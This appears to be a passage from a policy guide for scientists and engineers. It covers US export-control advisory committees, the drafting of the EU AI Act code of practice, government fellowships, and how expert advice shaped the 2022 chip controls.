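Every member needs either a top secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence or the Energy Department's "Q" clearance. In 2024 BIS asked committee members only for a secret-level clearance. Investigators examine an applicant's foreign relatives, travel and finances, and approval can take many months. Applicants still waiting may take part in work at their current clearance level. AI and quantum computing are international fields, so the stricter requirement probably rules out or discourages some of the people who know most about them.

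### What members see and cannot say

Members can see classified information and planned changes to the control list before publication. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all non-public information they learn there, classified or not. They must also keep the committee's internal deliberations confidential.

A member can still criticise a published rule in a newspaper. If the article mentions the committee, the member has to say that the views are personal and not those of the committee or the government. But the member cannot reveal that the committee discussed a better threshold and officials rejected it, even if the public would benefit from knowing.

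The agreement also makes it harder for members to check a draft, because an engineer who sees a proposed threshold can't show it to the colleague who designed the product it would cover. Confidential Wassenaar drafts have the same problem.

Members from outside the government serve as representatives, not as temporary government employees. In the United States, a representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry, and most federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply. Other members should expect an engineer from a chip company to argue for the chip industry's interests.

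### A public session of 36 seconds

Until mid-2025, outsiders could attend hours-long public sessions and question BIS staff. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reports that in June 2025 a BIS employee told the audience at the Regulations and Procedures committee that the bureau was working on a rule about subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. The remark alarmed exporters, who later had to deal with the affiliates rule.

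The committee's next public session, on 9 September, lasted 36 seconds. By then, the public sessions of the five most recent committee meetings had each lasted less than a minute, with every outside line muted. BIS told some members that it would limit most public sessions to 15 minutes online and that officials would need senior leaders' approval to give updates.

Former officials disagreed with the change. Borman, the dual-use expert who left BIS in 2025, said the open sessions had brought in views from people outside the committees. Another former official recalled useful advice on trade rules from two freight forwarders who had dialled in. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, was less sure the sessions had achieved much. Senior leaders rarely came, and Laird never got an answer after urging BIS to replace or revoke the AI Diffusion Rule. She said closed sessions would be fine if decision-makers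 attended, but she doubted BIS planned this.

The committees then stopped meeting. A 2025 calendar on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page lists 14 meetings from March to September, but BIS cancelled all seven planned from 16 October. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November may explain six of the cancellations, but the seventh meeting was due on 9 December, after the shutdown ended. The calendar fits Reinsch's complaint, in the CSIS column of spring 2026, that the committees were dormant.

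The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called a meeting of the emerging technology committee for 2 June 2026, with 15 minutes open to the public and up to six and a half hours closed. In its notice, BIS encouraged participants to identify technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be", but did not ask which controlled technologies should come off the list. Members could use confidential business information in the closed session. Outsiders could send written statements, so a small company without a seat could still get its data to the committee.

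By November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed only two committees, one on emerging technology and a new one on deregulation and simplification, and no upcoming meetings. The Information Systems committee was no longer listed. BIS may have closed the missing committees or merged them into the remaining two.

### H.R. 8284

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in April 2026 that would make it harder for BIS to let its committees lapse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 8284, would require eight committees, including ones on computing, biotechnology and weapons of mass destruction. Each would meet at least every 120 days and send a yearly assessment with recommendations to Congress and four cabinet secretaries. If each used as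 much money and staff time as the emerging technology committee, all eight would need about $220,000 and 2.4 staff posts a year.

The bill divides seats equally among national security experts, industry specialists and academics. The Office of Congressman Michael McCaul (2026) described the aim as committees made up of national security experts, but those experts would hold only a third of the seats. BIS would also have to publish the members' names and the meeting schedule, and send minutes to Congress within 30 days of each meeting.

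The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Licence Enhancement Act by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). O'Kane reported in June that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced the bill in the Senate and that the full House would consider it next (*Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*, 2026).

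McCaul also tried a faster route that month, offering a version as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the eight committees and the yearly assessments but dropped the equal division of seats, the published schedule and the minutes for Congress. The House passed the defence bill in July. The list of McCaul's successes in the Office of Congressman Michael McCaul's *McCaul Applauds House Passage of FY27 NDAA, Inclusion of Provisions He Championed* (2026) does not mention BIS, so the amendment probably was not included.

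### How thirteen experts drafted the EU code

The EU AI Act sets duties on "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

In the summer of 2024 the AI Office invited specialists to apply to lead the drafting. It looked for people with expertise, enough free time, and no financial or other interest that could affect their judgement. It also considered the balance of countries and genders. It chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

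Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics, publishers and civil society groups, sent comments and attended meetings, but the chairs decided what went into the text. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to respond. Further drafts followed in December and March. The law set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the developers' obligations began.

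The code shrank near the end, from 18 commitments in the March draft to 12 in the final text. One on transparency and one on copyright apply to all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The other ten, on safety and security, apply only to models with systemic risk.

Parts of the code went well beyond what legislators had spelled out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack. The paper also warns that the Act's reliance on codes and standards, which leave much to the companies' discretion, could weaken the limits on agents. A drafter on such a panel can therefore have more influence over the detail than most legislators, but the result binds only companies that choose to sign.

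### One risk across the drafts

Much can depend on which list an item is in, as the example of discrimination shows. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination as one of the main systemic risks, along with others such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Under those drafts, a developer would have had to assess, for example, whether its model could disadvantage job applicants from one ethnic group across thousands of employers.

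In the March 2025 draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a second list of risks that developers could consider. Civil society groups objected that a company would rarely investigate a risk if it didn't have to. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process around that time because it thought the draft neglected the threat to reliable information.

Both sides could cite the Act on whether discrimination is a systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination, and a widely used model could spread one bias much further than any single employer could.

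The final text is a compromise. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they have to consider discrimination. But a developer can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and assess it no further. The AI Office can question that conclusion if it has the staff to examine it.

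The rule on outside evaluators left similar room for judgement. The final text requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. It makes an exception if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, and another if the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is practical, because few organisations can test for bioweapons risks. But a company could also qualify for it by setting terms that good evaluators will not accept, so the AI Office would need to see those terms as well as the search results.

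### Who signed and who complained

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but said that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, thought the final text still placed a disproportionate burden on developers.

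Groups that represent authors, performers and publishers had the opposite complaint, that the copyright chapter did little to protect their work, and said the drafters had largely ignored their comments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had received privileged access. The AI Office had openly arranged separate workshops between the chairs and the developers, while most participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments.

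The separate workshops made sense because developers know how their testing works, and a voluntary code achieves little if they all refuse to sign. But being able to withhold their knowledge and signatures also gives developers more bargaining power than other participants. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the chairs struck a fair balance, since each side had reason to complain about any text short of what it wanted. A record of which proposals came from the workshops, and why the chairs accepted or rejected them, would be better evidence.

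### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a standing scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks.

The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. It can do this if it suspects the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. For example, panel members might find that a model below the Act's compute threshold performs as well as models above it. They can then send an alert, and the Commission can bring the model under the stricter rules.

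After an alert, the Commission can investigate the model and may appoint panel members as evaluators. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The panel can't order any of these steps, and the Commission can decide to do nothing. But if the harm later occurred, the Commission would be in the awkward position of having received a written warning with reasons. BIS's committee members can make recommendations, but their charter gives them no comparable way to start a formal investigation.

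### Studies of whether committees sway agencies

In *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2001), Steven Balla and John Wright examined appointments to the council that advises the Environmental Protection Agency on drinking water. The membership broadly reflected the interests that had been active when Congress worked on drinking-water law. They concluded that such committees can help Congress monitor an agency through the groups Congress already listens to. The study provides much stronger evidence about how members get their seats than about whether the agency acts on their advice.

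The best data on whether regulators follow advice come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts vote in public on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) compared these votes with the agency's decisions, covering 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. The agency's actions matched 88 percent of the votes on approval. It approved 97 percent of the new drugs that received a positive vote and 33 percent of those that received a negative one.

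Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22 percent of the time from 2008 to 2015, so the rate depends partly on the period and on how researchers count disagreements. Neither figure measures the committees' influence directly, because committee members and FDA staff read the same trial results and would often agree even if they never met. A better test would compare similar drugs that did and did not go to a committee, but the FDA decides which drugs to send.

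Susan Moffitt examined that choice in a 2010 article and in *Making Policy Public* (2014). She found from the FDA's drug review records that the agency was more likely to seek public advice on products that were new or carried uncertain risks, where a mistake could damage its reputation. Committees may therefore be most useful to officials when a decision is hard, but officials may also want someone to share the blame. The agency can also seek advice less often. Daval and colleagues found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

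Researchers could not do the same kind of study on BIS's emerging technology committee. Drug committees answer a fairly narrow question in public, so researchers can compare the vote with the decision. BIS's committee discusses its recommendations in private, and the law exempts it from the usual duty to open its records. H.R. 8284 originally proposed sending minutes to Congress, which would at least have let legislators make the comparison.

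Members of the FDA's drug advisory committees used to vote one after another, which let later voters follow earlier ones. In 2007 the FDA began to have them vote at the same time. A specialist on any committee can get some of the same benefit by writing down a view, with reasons, before the discussion starts.

### Before accepting a seat

A specialist who joins a BIS committee accepts a non-disclosure agreement, giving up some freedom to speak in exchange for a chance to correct a draft early. This is worthwhile if the committee meets, discusses real drafts, and people who can change those drafts listen. If the meetings get cancelled, the specialist loses that chance but is still bound by the agreement. A former member who is willing to talk can usually say how often the committee met in the past year and whether any decision-makers came, without revealing what anyone said.

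Deciding whether to join is hardest for researchers who publish on the committee's subject. Suppose a physicist who studies errors in quantum computers learns on a committee which error rate worries the government. The physicist may later reach the same number independently but be unable to prove they did so. Before joining, they can ask the agency in writing whether planned papers and talks may go ahead, and keep dated copies of unpublished work. Someone whose main contribution is public criticism may do better to stay outside, send the committee written statements and remain free to publish them.

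Specialists also need to know whom they speak for. An engineer who represents a company on a BIS committee should find out before the first meeting whether the company will accept advice that costs it sales. If it won't, the engineer can still supply accurate data and explain how products work, but should tell the other members when a position is the company's. The EU's code chairs and scientific panel members must be independent, so the same engineer would probably have to leave the company to take either role. Academics have fewer such ties, but any with research grants from the companies concerned should disclose them.

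The main danger for drafters on a panel is being held responsible for text they did not fully control. The EU's chairs had to satisfy companies that could refuse to sign, officials who had to judge the code adequate and groups that could walk out. A drafter can ask at the start who has the final say over the text, whether the panel will publish its reasons for major changes, and whether members may publish a dissent. If they may not, resigning may be the only way to object in public.

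## How to work inside a regulator or legislature

A specialist who wants to work on rules every day has to join the staff that writes them. Some join for a year, on a fellowship or on loan from a university, and others take a government job. The route affects how long they stay and whether they see draft rules.

### Fellowships

In a policy fellowship, an outside organisation recruits a scientist or engineer to work under the direction of a government office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the best-known American programme since 1973, mainly for people with doctorates. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Horizon recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and places them in agencies, Congress and think tanks.

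The pay figures below come from TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* for 2027 and *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* for 2026, Opportunity Desk (2025) for Horizon's 2026 fellows, and the National Academies' *NASEM Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship Program*. The AAAS range is approximate.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | One year, often renewable in agencies | About $80,000 to $120,000 a year | Mostly scientific societies and foundations in Congress, and usually the host in agencies |
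| TechCongress, early career | 10 to 11 months | $6,500 a month | TechCongress |
| TechCongress, mid-career | 12 to 13 months | $96,750 | TechCongress |
| Horizon | One to two years | $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care | Horizon |
| National Academies, biotechnology rules | Six months | $70,000 in total, without employee benefits | National Academies |

Fellows in Congress do much the same work as other staff, including drafting bills, though only a member can introduce one. In an agency, a fellow who is not a federal employee can analyse a problem and suggest wording, but an official has to make the decisions. Seniority also affects where fellows work and what they do. Horizon's junior fellows can work only in think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In 2026 Horizon added a senior level for people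 with about twelve or more years' experience, who would typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

The AAAS programme does not seem to lead to BIS. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists only one part of the Commerce Department, the standards institute NIST, among the host agencies for 2026–27. Congress offers a better route into export controls. One of the 15 fellows in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* works on export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved H.R. 8284, the bill on BIS's advisory committees. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that a former fellow took a permanent job with the same committee in 2025, covering controls on emerging technology. TechCongress does not say whether either worked on the bill.

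The AAAS programme shrank by 47 percent in a year, from 281 fellows in 2024–25 (AAAS, *Program History*) to 148 the next year (AAAS, *2025 STPF fellowship template media release*, 2026). Some of the drop may be temporary, because fellows waiting for security clearances start late. But agencies pay for most of their own fellows, so budget cuts presumably explain much of it. One former host, the foreign aid agency USAID, closed in 2025. Of the 148 fellows, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, including six in a special AI group.

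Horizon expanded in the same period, recruiting in summer 2026 for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Opportunity Desk describes the fellowship as full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices, starting as soon as possible.

### Loans, direct hire and special pay

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state government or a federally funded laboratory for up to two years, and extend the assignment to four. The person can stay on the home institution's payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the salary. A professor can therefore help draft a rule without giving up tenure or taking a pay cut. Most federal conflict-of-interest laws apply during the assignment.

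The National Science Foundation has relied heavily on such people, whom it calls rotators. It eliminated three-quarters of its rotator posts in 2025, according to Ground News' *10,000+ STEM Ph.D.s Exit Federal Agencies in 2025*, which summarises an analysis by the journal Science. Rotators made up 45 percent of the 204 scientists with doctorates who left that year. Most rotators handled research grants rather than rules, but the cuts show how easily an agency can end such arrangements.

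The Office of Personnel Management can let agencies fill permanent jobs without the usual ranking of candidates, as it did across the government for several kinds of AI post in late 2023. An agency can also ask for "critical position pay", which could reach $250,600 in 2025, about $55,000 above the normal ceiling. The law limits this to 800 posts government-wide, so it cannot close the pay gap for ordinary engineers.

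In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. As federal employees, they could in principle work on rules, but the scheme mainly seeks people to build and modernise government software. A programmer hired to repair a benefits system is unlikely to work on export controls.

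A permanent engineer at BIS works much more directly on the text of the rules. A federal profile, *Jason Chauvin*, describes a senior engineer who joined the bureau in January 2021. Chauvin handles licences in three of the control list's ten categories, represents the Commerce Department in licensing talks with other agencies, and works on changes to the Wassenaar lists. An engineer in this role can notice an unclear control-list phrase while handling a licence application and then try to change it internationally, and few fellows stay long enough to do both.

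### The British and American AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was one of the first government bodies to recruit AI researchers in large numbers. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, more than half of the pay was a special allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance let the institute pay researchers much more than other officials of the same grade without changing the pay scale for everyone.

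The institute tests advanced AI models and publishes research, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its staff draft test methods, technical reports and advice to ministers. Other departments write any binding rules.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, and its permanent staff are federal employees under NIST's own pay system. The government created it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025, a few months after its first director left. It writes voluntary guidelines, tests models by agreement with American companies, and evaluates foreign models. Evaluations like its 2025 study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek could help BIS decide whether a chip control is working.

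The centre and BIS are both in the Commerce Department, so a BIS drafter can easily consult the centre's engineers, but this helps only when BIS writes the rule.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. The British allowance addresses part of that problem. Researchers may also find a testing institute more attractive than a licensing office because they can keep doing research there.

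### The weeks before a rule appears

GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* describes in unusual detail how BIS prepared the October 2022 chip rule. Several departments supplied expertise, but only Commerce, which includes BIS, drafted the rule. Officials began in spring 2022, using information the National Security Council had sent in January and comments from the 2018 consultation on emerging technologies. Energy Department specialists helped with the science, and BIS's Information Systems committee advised on how to limit market disruption. The White House budget office then reviewed the text and asked six other departments to review it too.

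An engineer's job during this period is largely to explain what each phrase would do. For example, the 2022 rule covered chips above a certain calculation speed that could also exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. A lawyer might ask whether that meant 600 in each direction or in total. If it had meant each direction, the rule would have failed, because it would have exempted the A100, which sends 300 gigabytes a second and receives 300. The final text specified the total for both directions, so the rule covered the A100.

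The text also excluded a chip's connection to its own memory. Without that exclusion, the rule would have covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that was over the limit on calculation speed and reads its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second. A reviewer unaware of this might have wanted to delete the exclusion to make the rule simpler and stricter. An engineer who runs the catch-and-miss test can find the problem in minutes, while a lawyer may have no reason to suspect it.

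Edits from other departments need the same checks. Suppose another department had asked BIS to lower the transfer limit from 600 to 400. That would have covered Nvidia's A800, which ran at exactly 400, but Nvidia could have sold a version that ran at 390. It would have been more useful to advise BIS to stop requiring that a chip reach both speeds before restricting it, a change BIS made a year later.

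BIS consulted specialists inside and outside the government, but the rule still had this gap. The reason is unclear from GAO's account. Perhaps nobody pointed out the gap, or perhaps officials knew about it and preferred a narrow rule.

Officials also have to decide whether to have a control at all. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, described a checklist for major controls in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*:

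- What is the control meant to achieve, and is it likely to achieve it?
- Can the government enforce it?
- What will it do to industry?
- Does it need allies?
- How is the other side likely to retaliate?

An engineer can help most with the first three. Estevez used similar reasoning to reject an early version of the affiliates rule. He thought BIS should investigate subsidiaries itself and list the dangerous ones, because some were harmless and exporters needed a clear list. He added that working out ownership was hard even for the government.

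Short-term appointments can fit poorly with rulemaking schedules. An AAAS fellow who started a one-year term in September 2022 would have arrived about five weeks before the first chip rule and left before the October 2023 revision.

### A year in Congress

Drafting bills is often a small part of a congressional fellow's job. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson, a roboticist, describes a year with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee met almost every week to hear witnesses or amend bills. For each meeting the senator planned to attend, staff spent two to five days on a briefing memo, with questions that a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes. Nickelson also drafted bills with offices of both parties and explained to colleagues why companies spend millions protecting the weights of an AI model. Longer projects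 mostly had to wait until Congress was in recess.

A specialist who asks a company for a precise number at a public hearing can get a fact on the record that someone drafting a law or rule will later need. Nickelson recalls asking lobbyists technical questions that showed their company was not really trying to solve a problem.

Some fellows do see their text become law. One describes in IEEE-USA InSight updating a bill on training technology leaders at national laboratories, working with its Republican cosponsor and reintroducing it in the Senate. It passed as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Only 2 to 3 percent of bills become law, and it probably helped that Luján had already developed this one and got it through the House. A fellow with ten months may do better to improve a bill that already has supporters than to start one.

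Other fellows spend little time on their own subject. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Cook describes arriving at a House office in 2021, on the day Kabul fell, hoping to reform the patent system. A colleague who knew Cook had been in the army said, "See what you can do about Afghanistan." The office directly helped 74 Americans leave safely. A donor who had funded technical advice on patents would have got very little that summer, though Cook did some technology policy later and considers the Afghanistan work some of the most rewarding of the fellowship.

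### What happens to fellows afterwards

By late 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows TechCongress had placed (27 percent) were working as congressional staff. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says about a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry in policy jobs. But a TechCongress job advertisement says more than two-thirds stay in the "public sector". These figures roughly agree if "public sector" includes think tanks, though readers of the advertisement would probably not assume it does.

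Horizon's results are harder to check. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing with a machine-written summary, says that more than 90 percent of Horizon alumni move into full-time government roles. It gives no count or dates. Horizon also places people in think tanks, so the original figure may have included policy jobs outside government.

AAAS's *About Alumni* reports that 76 percent of former fellows continued to advocate for specific policies and 88 percent gained lasting professional connections. These figures show that fellows valued the year, but not whether it changed a policy or what they would have done without it.

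The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, compared people who took public-sector fellowships with finalists who did not. The finalists were more likely than the fellows to work later in universities, professional services or other private firms. This suggests that fellowships bring some early-career people into government and help keep them there. But finalists who turned down a place may have been less interested in government from the start, and selectors may have rejected others who were less suited to it.

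That study measures careers rather than influence on rules. The evidence for contributions to policy is mostly lists that the programmes compile themselves. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies and "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The first claim is modest and plausible, but the second is hard to assess because the Senate passed the final bill by unanimous consent, and it might well have passed without any fellow's help.

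None of these lists has a comparison group, but researchers could find one. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so each year they turn some offices down. Comparing the later bills or rules of those offices with those of the offices fellows chose would be much more informative than asking alumni what they achieved. The comparison would still be somewhat biased, since fellows probably choose the more active offices.

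### How these jobs go wrong

A specialist may have the right answer but no influence over the decision. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blamed much of BIS's trouble on its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff", according to *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). She belongs to the opposition party, but her charge fits what Bloomberg's sources said about the ignored warning on the affiliates rule. A junior fellow with a sympathetic chief of staff may have more influence than a senior engineer whose memos don't reach the decision-makers. Before accepting a post, a specialist can ask who they would report to and whether they would see drafts while other departments can still change them.

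Technical knowledge also gets out of date. An AI researcher who joined the government in 2023 might have considered Nvidia's H20 chip fairly harmless, but that judgement no longer held by late 2024. Bringing in staff on loan from universities and having specialists work in a testing institute help to keep knowledge current. But if staff rotate often, new arrivals won't know why a rule's previous wording failed.

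A specialist's job may disappear when leaders change. Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the federal workforce, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the National Security Council and the Commerce Department lost technical staff.

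Few of the departures were formal layoffs. According to *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), the Genetic Literacy Project's repost of the *Science* analysis, layoffs made up more than 6 percent of departures at only one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most people retired or resigned, though buyout offers, fear of dismissal and disagreement with the administration probably influenced many of them. Permanent status therefore protects a specialist less than it seems to, and a fellow paid from outside may sometimes be safer than an official.

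Anyone who may leave within a year should record why each phrase and number is in the text and which alternatives the drafters rejected. The officials who set the computer threshold in 2006 left no such record.

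## How to judge whether experts changed a rule, and in whose interest

When drafters keep no record of their reasons, outsiders have to infer who influenced a rule from dates, wording and interviews. Most of the advisers, officials and lobbyists who describe what happened have something to gain from their accounts.

### Four tests of influence

1. Did the advice reach officials before they settled the text? They may have made the main decision a year or more before publication.
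2. Does the text contain something peculiar to the adviser? Several people can have the same idea, so an odd number, an unusual definition or a copied mistake is much better evidence.
3. Would officials have written the same rule anyway? Look for other people who proposed it and for earlier steps in the same direction.
4. What do the officials say, including those who lost the argument? Someone who opposed a rule has little reason to flatter its authors.

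The wording of the 2017 revision to the intrusion software entry is fairly good evidence that specialists influenced it, because "command and control" is a security specialist's term. It is much harder to credit a change to an adviser who only asked for narrow definitions, since hundreds of others ask for the same thing.

Evidence is often scarce because governments negotiate in private and an interim final rule has no public draft to compare with the final text. Advisers also tend to overstate their influence, because think tanks and fellowship programmes have to show donors results.

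Researchers bias their findings by studying famous successes. They start from a rule that changed and look back for someone who recommended the change, and on a popular subject they will nearly always find one. A fairer study would list everything a think tank recommended in a given year and count how much of it governments adopted.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment are a good case for these tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, had both worked on the subject beforehand. Jason Matheny directed CSET, and its researchers included Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan. Chris McGuire led research at the commission. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. Gregory Allen, an analyst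 at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question.

The dates support the claim. CSET's main papers came out in 2020 and January 2021, and the commission reported in 2021. A 2026 study by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, found that the National Security Council's technology staff had settled their approach by summer 2021 and had a first plan by the end of that year. This timetable fits a report in The Wire China that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the measures planned for China should not also apply to Russia.

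The account BIS gave GAO starts in spring 2022, after the White House had made the most important choices.

The published advice matches the 2022 rule less well than the dates do. In October 2020, CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* pointed out that the American control lists did not cover graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. The 2022 rule added the fastest of them. But in January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips while limiting its access to what it needed to make its own. Carrick Flynn's earlier CSET paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), had also warned of import substitution, in which China replaces foreign products with its own. The 2022 rule departed from the January 2021 advice by cutting off the best chips as well as the equipment.

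Treasury officials argued for keeping China dependent on American technology, but they lost. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the National Security Council's staff believed that AI capabilities would rise steeply with computing power, and that China could combine many older chips to match a few new ones. The staff worked with the Pentagon and had informal channels to leading AI companies, so some of the most influential advice may have been given in conversations that left no public record.

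BIS told GAO that it had asked experts in federal agencies and companies how to set the rule's technical specifications, and the limits closely follow Nvidia's data sheet for the A100. This evidence doesn't suggest that a think tank supplied the numbers either.

### Rival explanations

The first Trump administration had already put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but suppliers kept selling to the company by shipping goods from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration extended the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods made abroad with American technology. It also pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. McGuire told The Wire China that these actions had shown officials they had the legal tools. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra likewise traced the contest to Trump-era action against Huawei and another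 Chinese company, ZTE.

CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists the commission and the Center for a New American Security as having suggested equipment controls similar to CSET's. The commission's recommendation, which MassPoint PLLC quotes, concerned AI hardware, "in particular" chipmaking equipment. The government would probably have adopted some form of equipment control without CSET's advice.

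Events in 2022 explain the rule's timing better than they explain its content. China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit on 2 August, and one official told the Carnegie Endowment researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for its A100 and H100 chips. Public excitement about AI cannot have caused the rule, because ChatGPT appeared about eight weeks after it, which also comes up in the interview with McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*.

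Alan Estevez told The Wire China that the reason for the controls was concern about military AI. That concern explains why officials wanted to act, but not why they banned the chips when Treasury, with much the same information, preferred to let sales continue. A dispute in 2023 suggests that it mattered who took part in the decision. According to one of The Wire China's sources, the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the other three agencies refused. If different people had held the White House posts in 2022, Treasury and Commerce might have won then.

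The interviews deserve somewhat less than full weight. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, but the acknowledgments in the Carnegie Endowment study include several people the magazine quotes, among them Sullivan and McGuire, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Chivvis and Hsia themselves warn of possible "self-aggrandizements" by interviewees. The best support comes from officials in other departments. A senior Treasury official described the same disagreement, and a former Commerce official said Chhabra knew what he wanted from his first day.

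The two accounts also disagree about whether equipment makers supported the controls. The Carnegie Endowment study says they were generally more supportive because they sold less to China. The Wire China reports that the three largest American equipment makers argued that the controls were stifling their ability to compete with foreign rivals, hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent many letters to officials and legislators. The Wire China's account is more convincing because Lam Research, one of the three, earned roughly 30 percent of its revenue in China, a larger share than Nvidia did.

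| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers found a gap in the control list before officials filled it | A dated paper | Strong |
| CSET's papers led to the equipment controls | The rule matches the advice, but others gave the same advice and the previous administration had begun to act on it | Moderate |
| CSET's papers led to the ban on AI chips | The January 2021 paper favoured continued imports | Weak |
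| Former CSET and commission staff pushed the chip ban through from inside government | Two overlapping sets of interviews, with support from rival departments | Fairly strong |
| A think tank supplied the numerical limits | The main accounts do not mention it | None |

### Capture through information

The chip controls hurt Nvidia, the largest company they covered. China provided 21 percent of its revenue in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024, although its revenue from China nearly tripled because its sales were growing rapidly everywhere. But American AI developers stood to gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, and some were in touch with the officials. That does not make the controls regulatory capture, because companies can give officials accurate information and profit from the resulting rule while the public still ends up better off.

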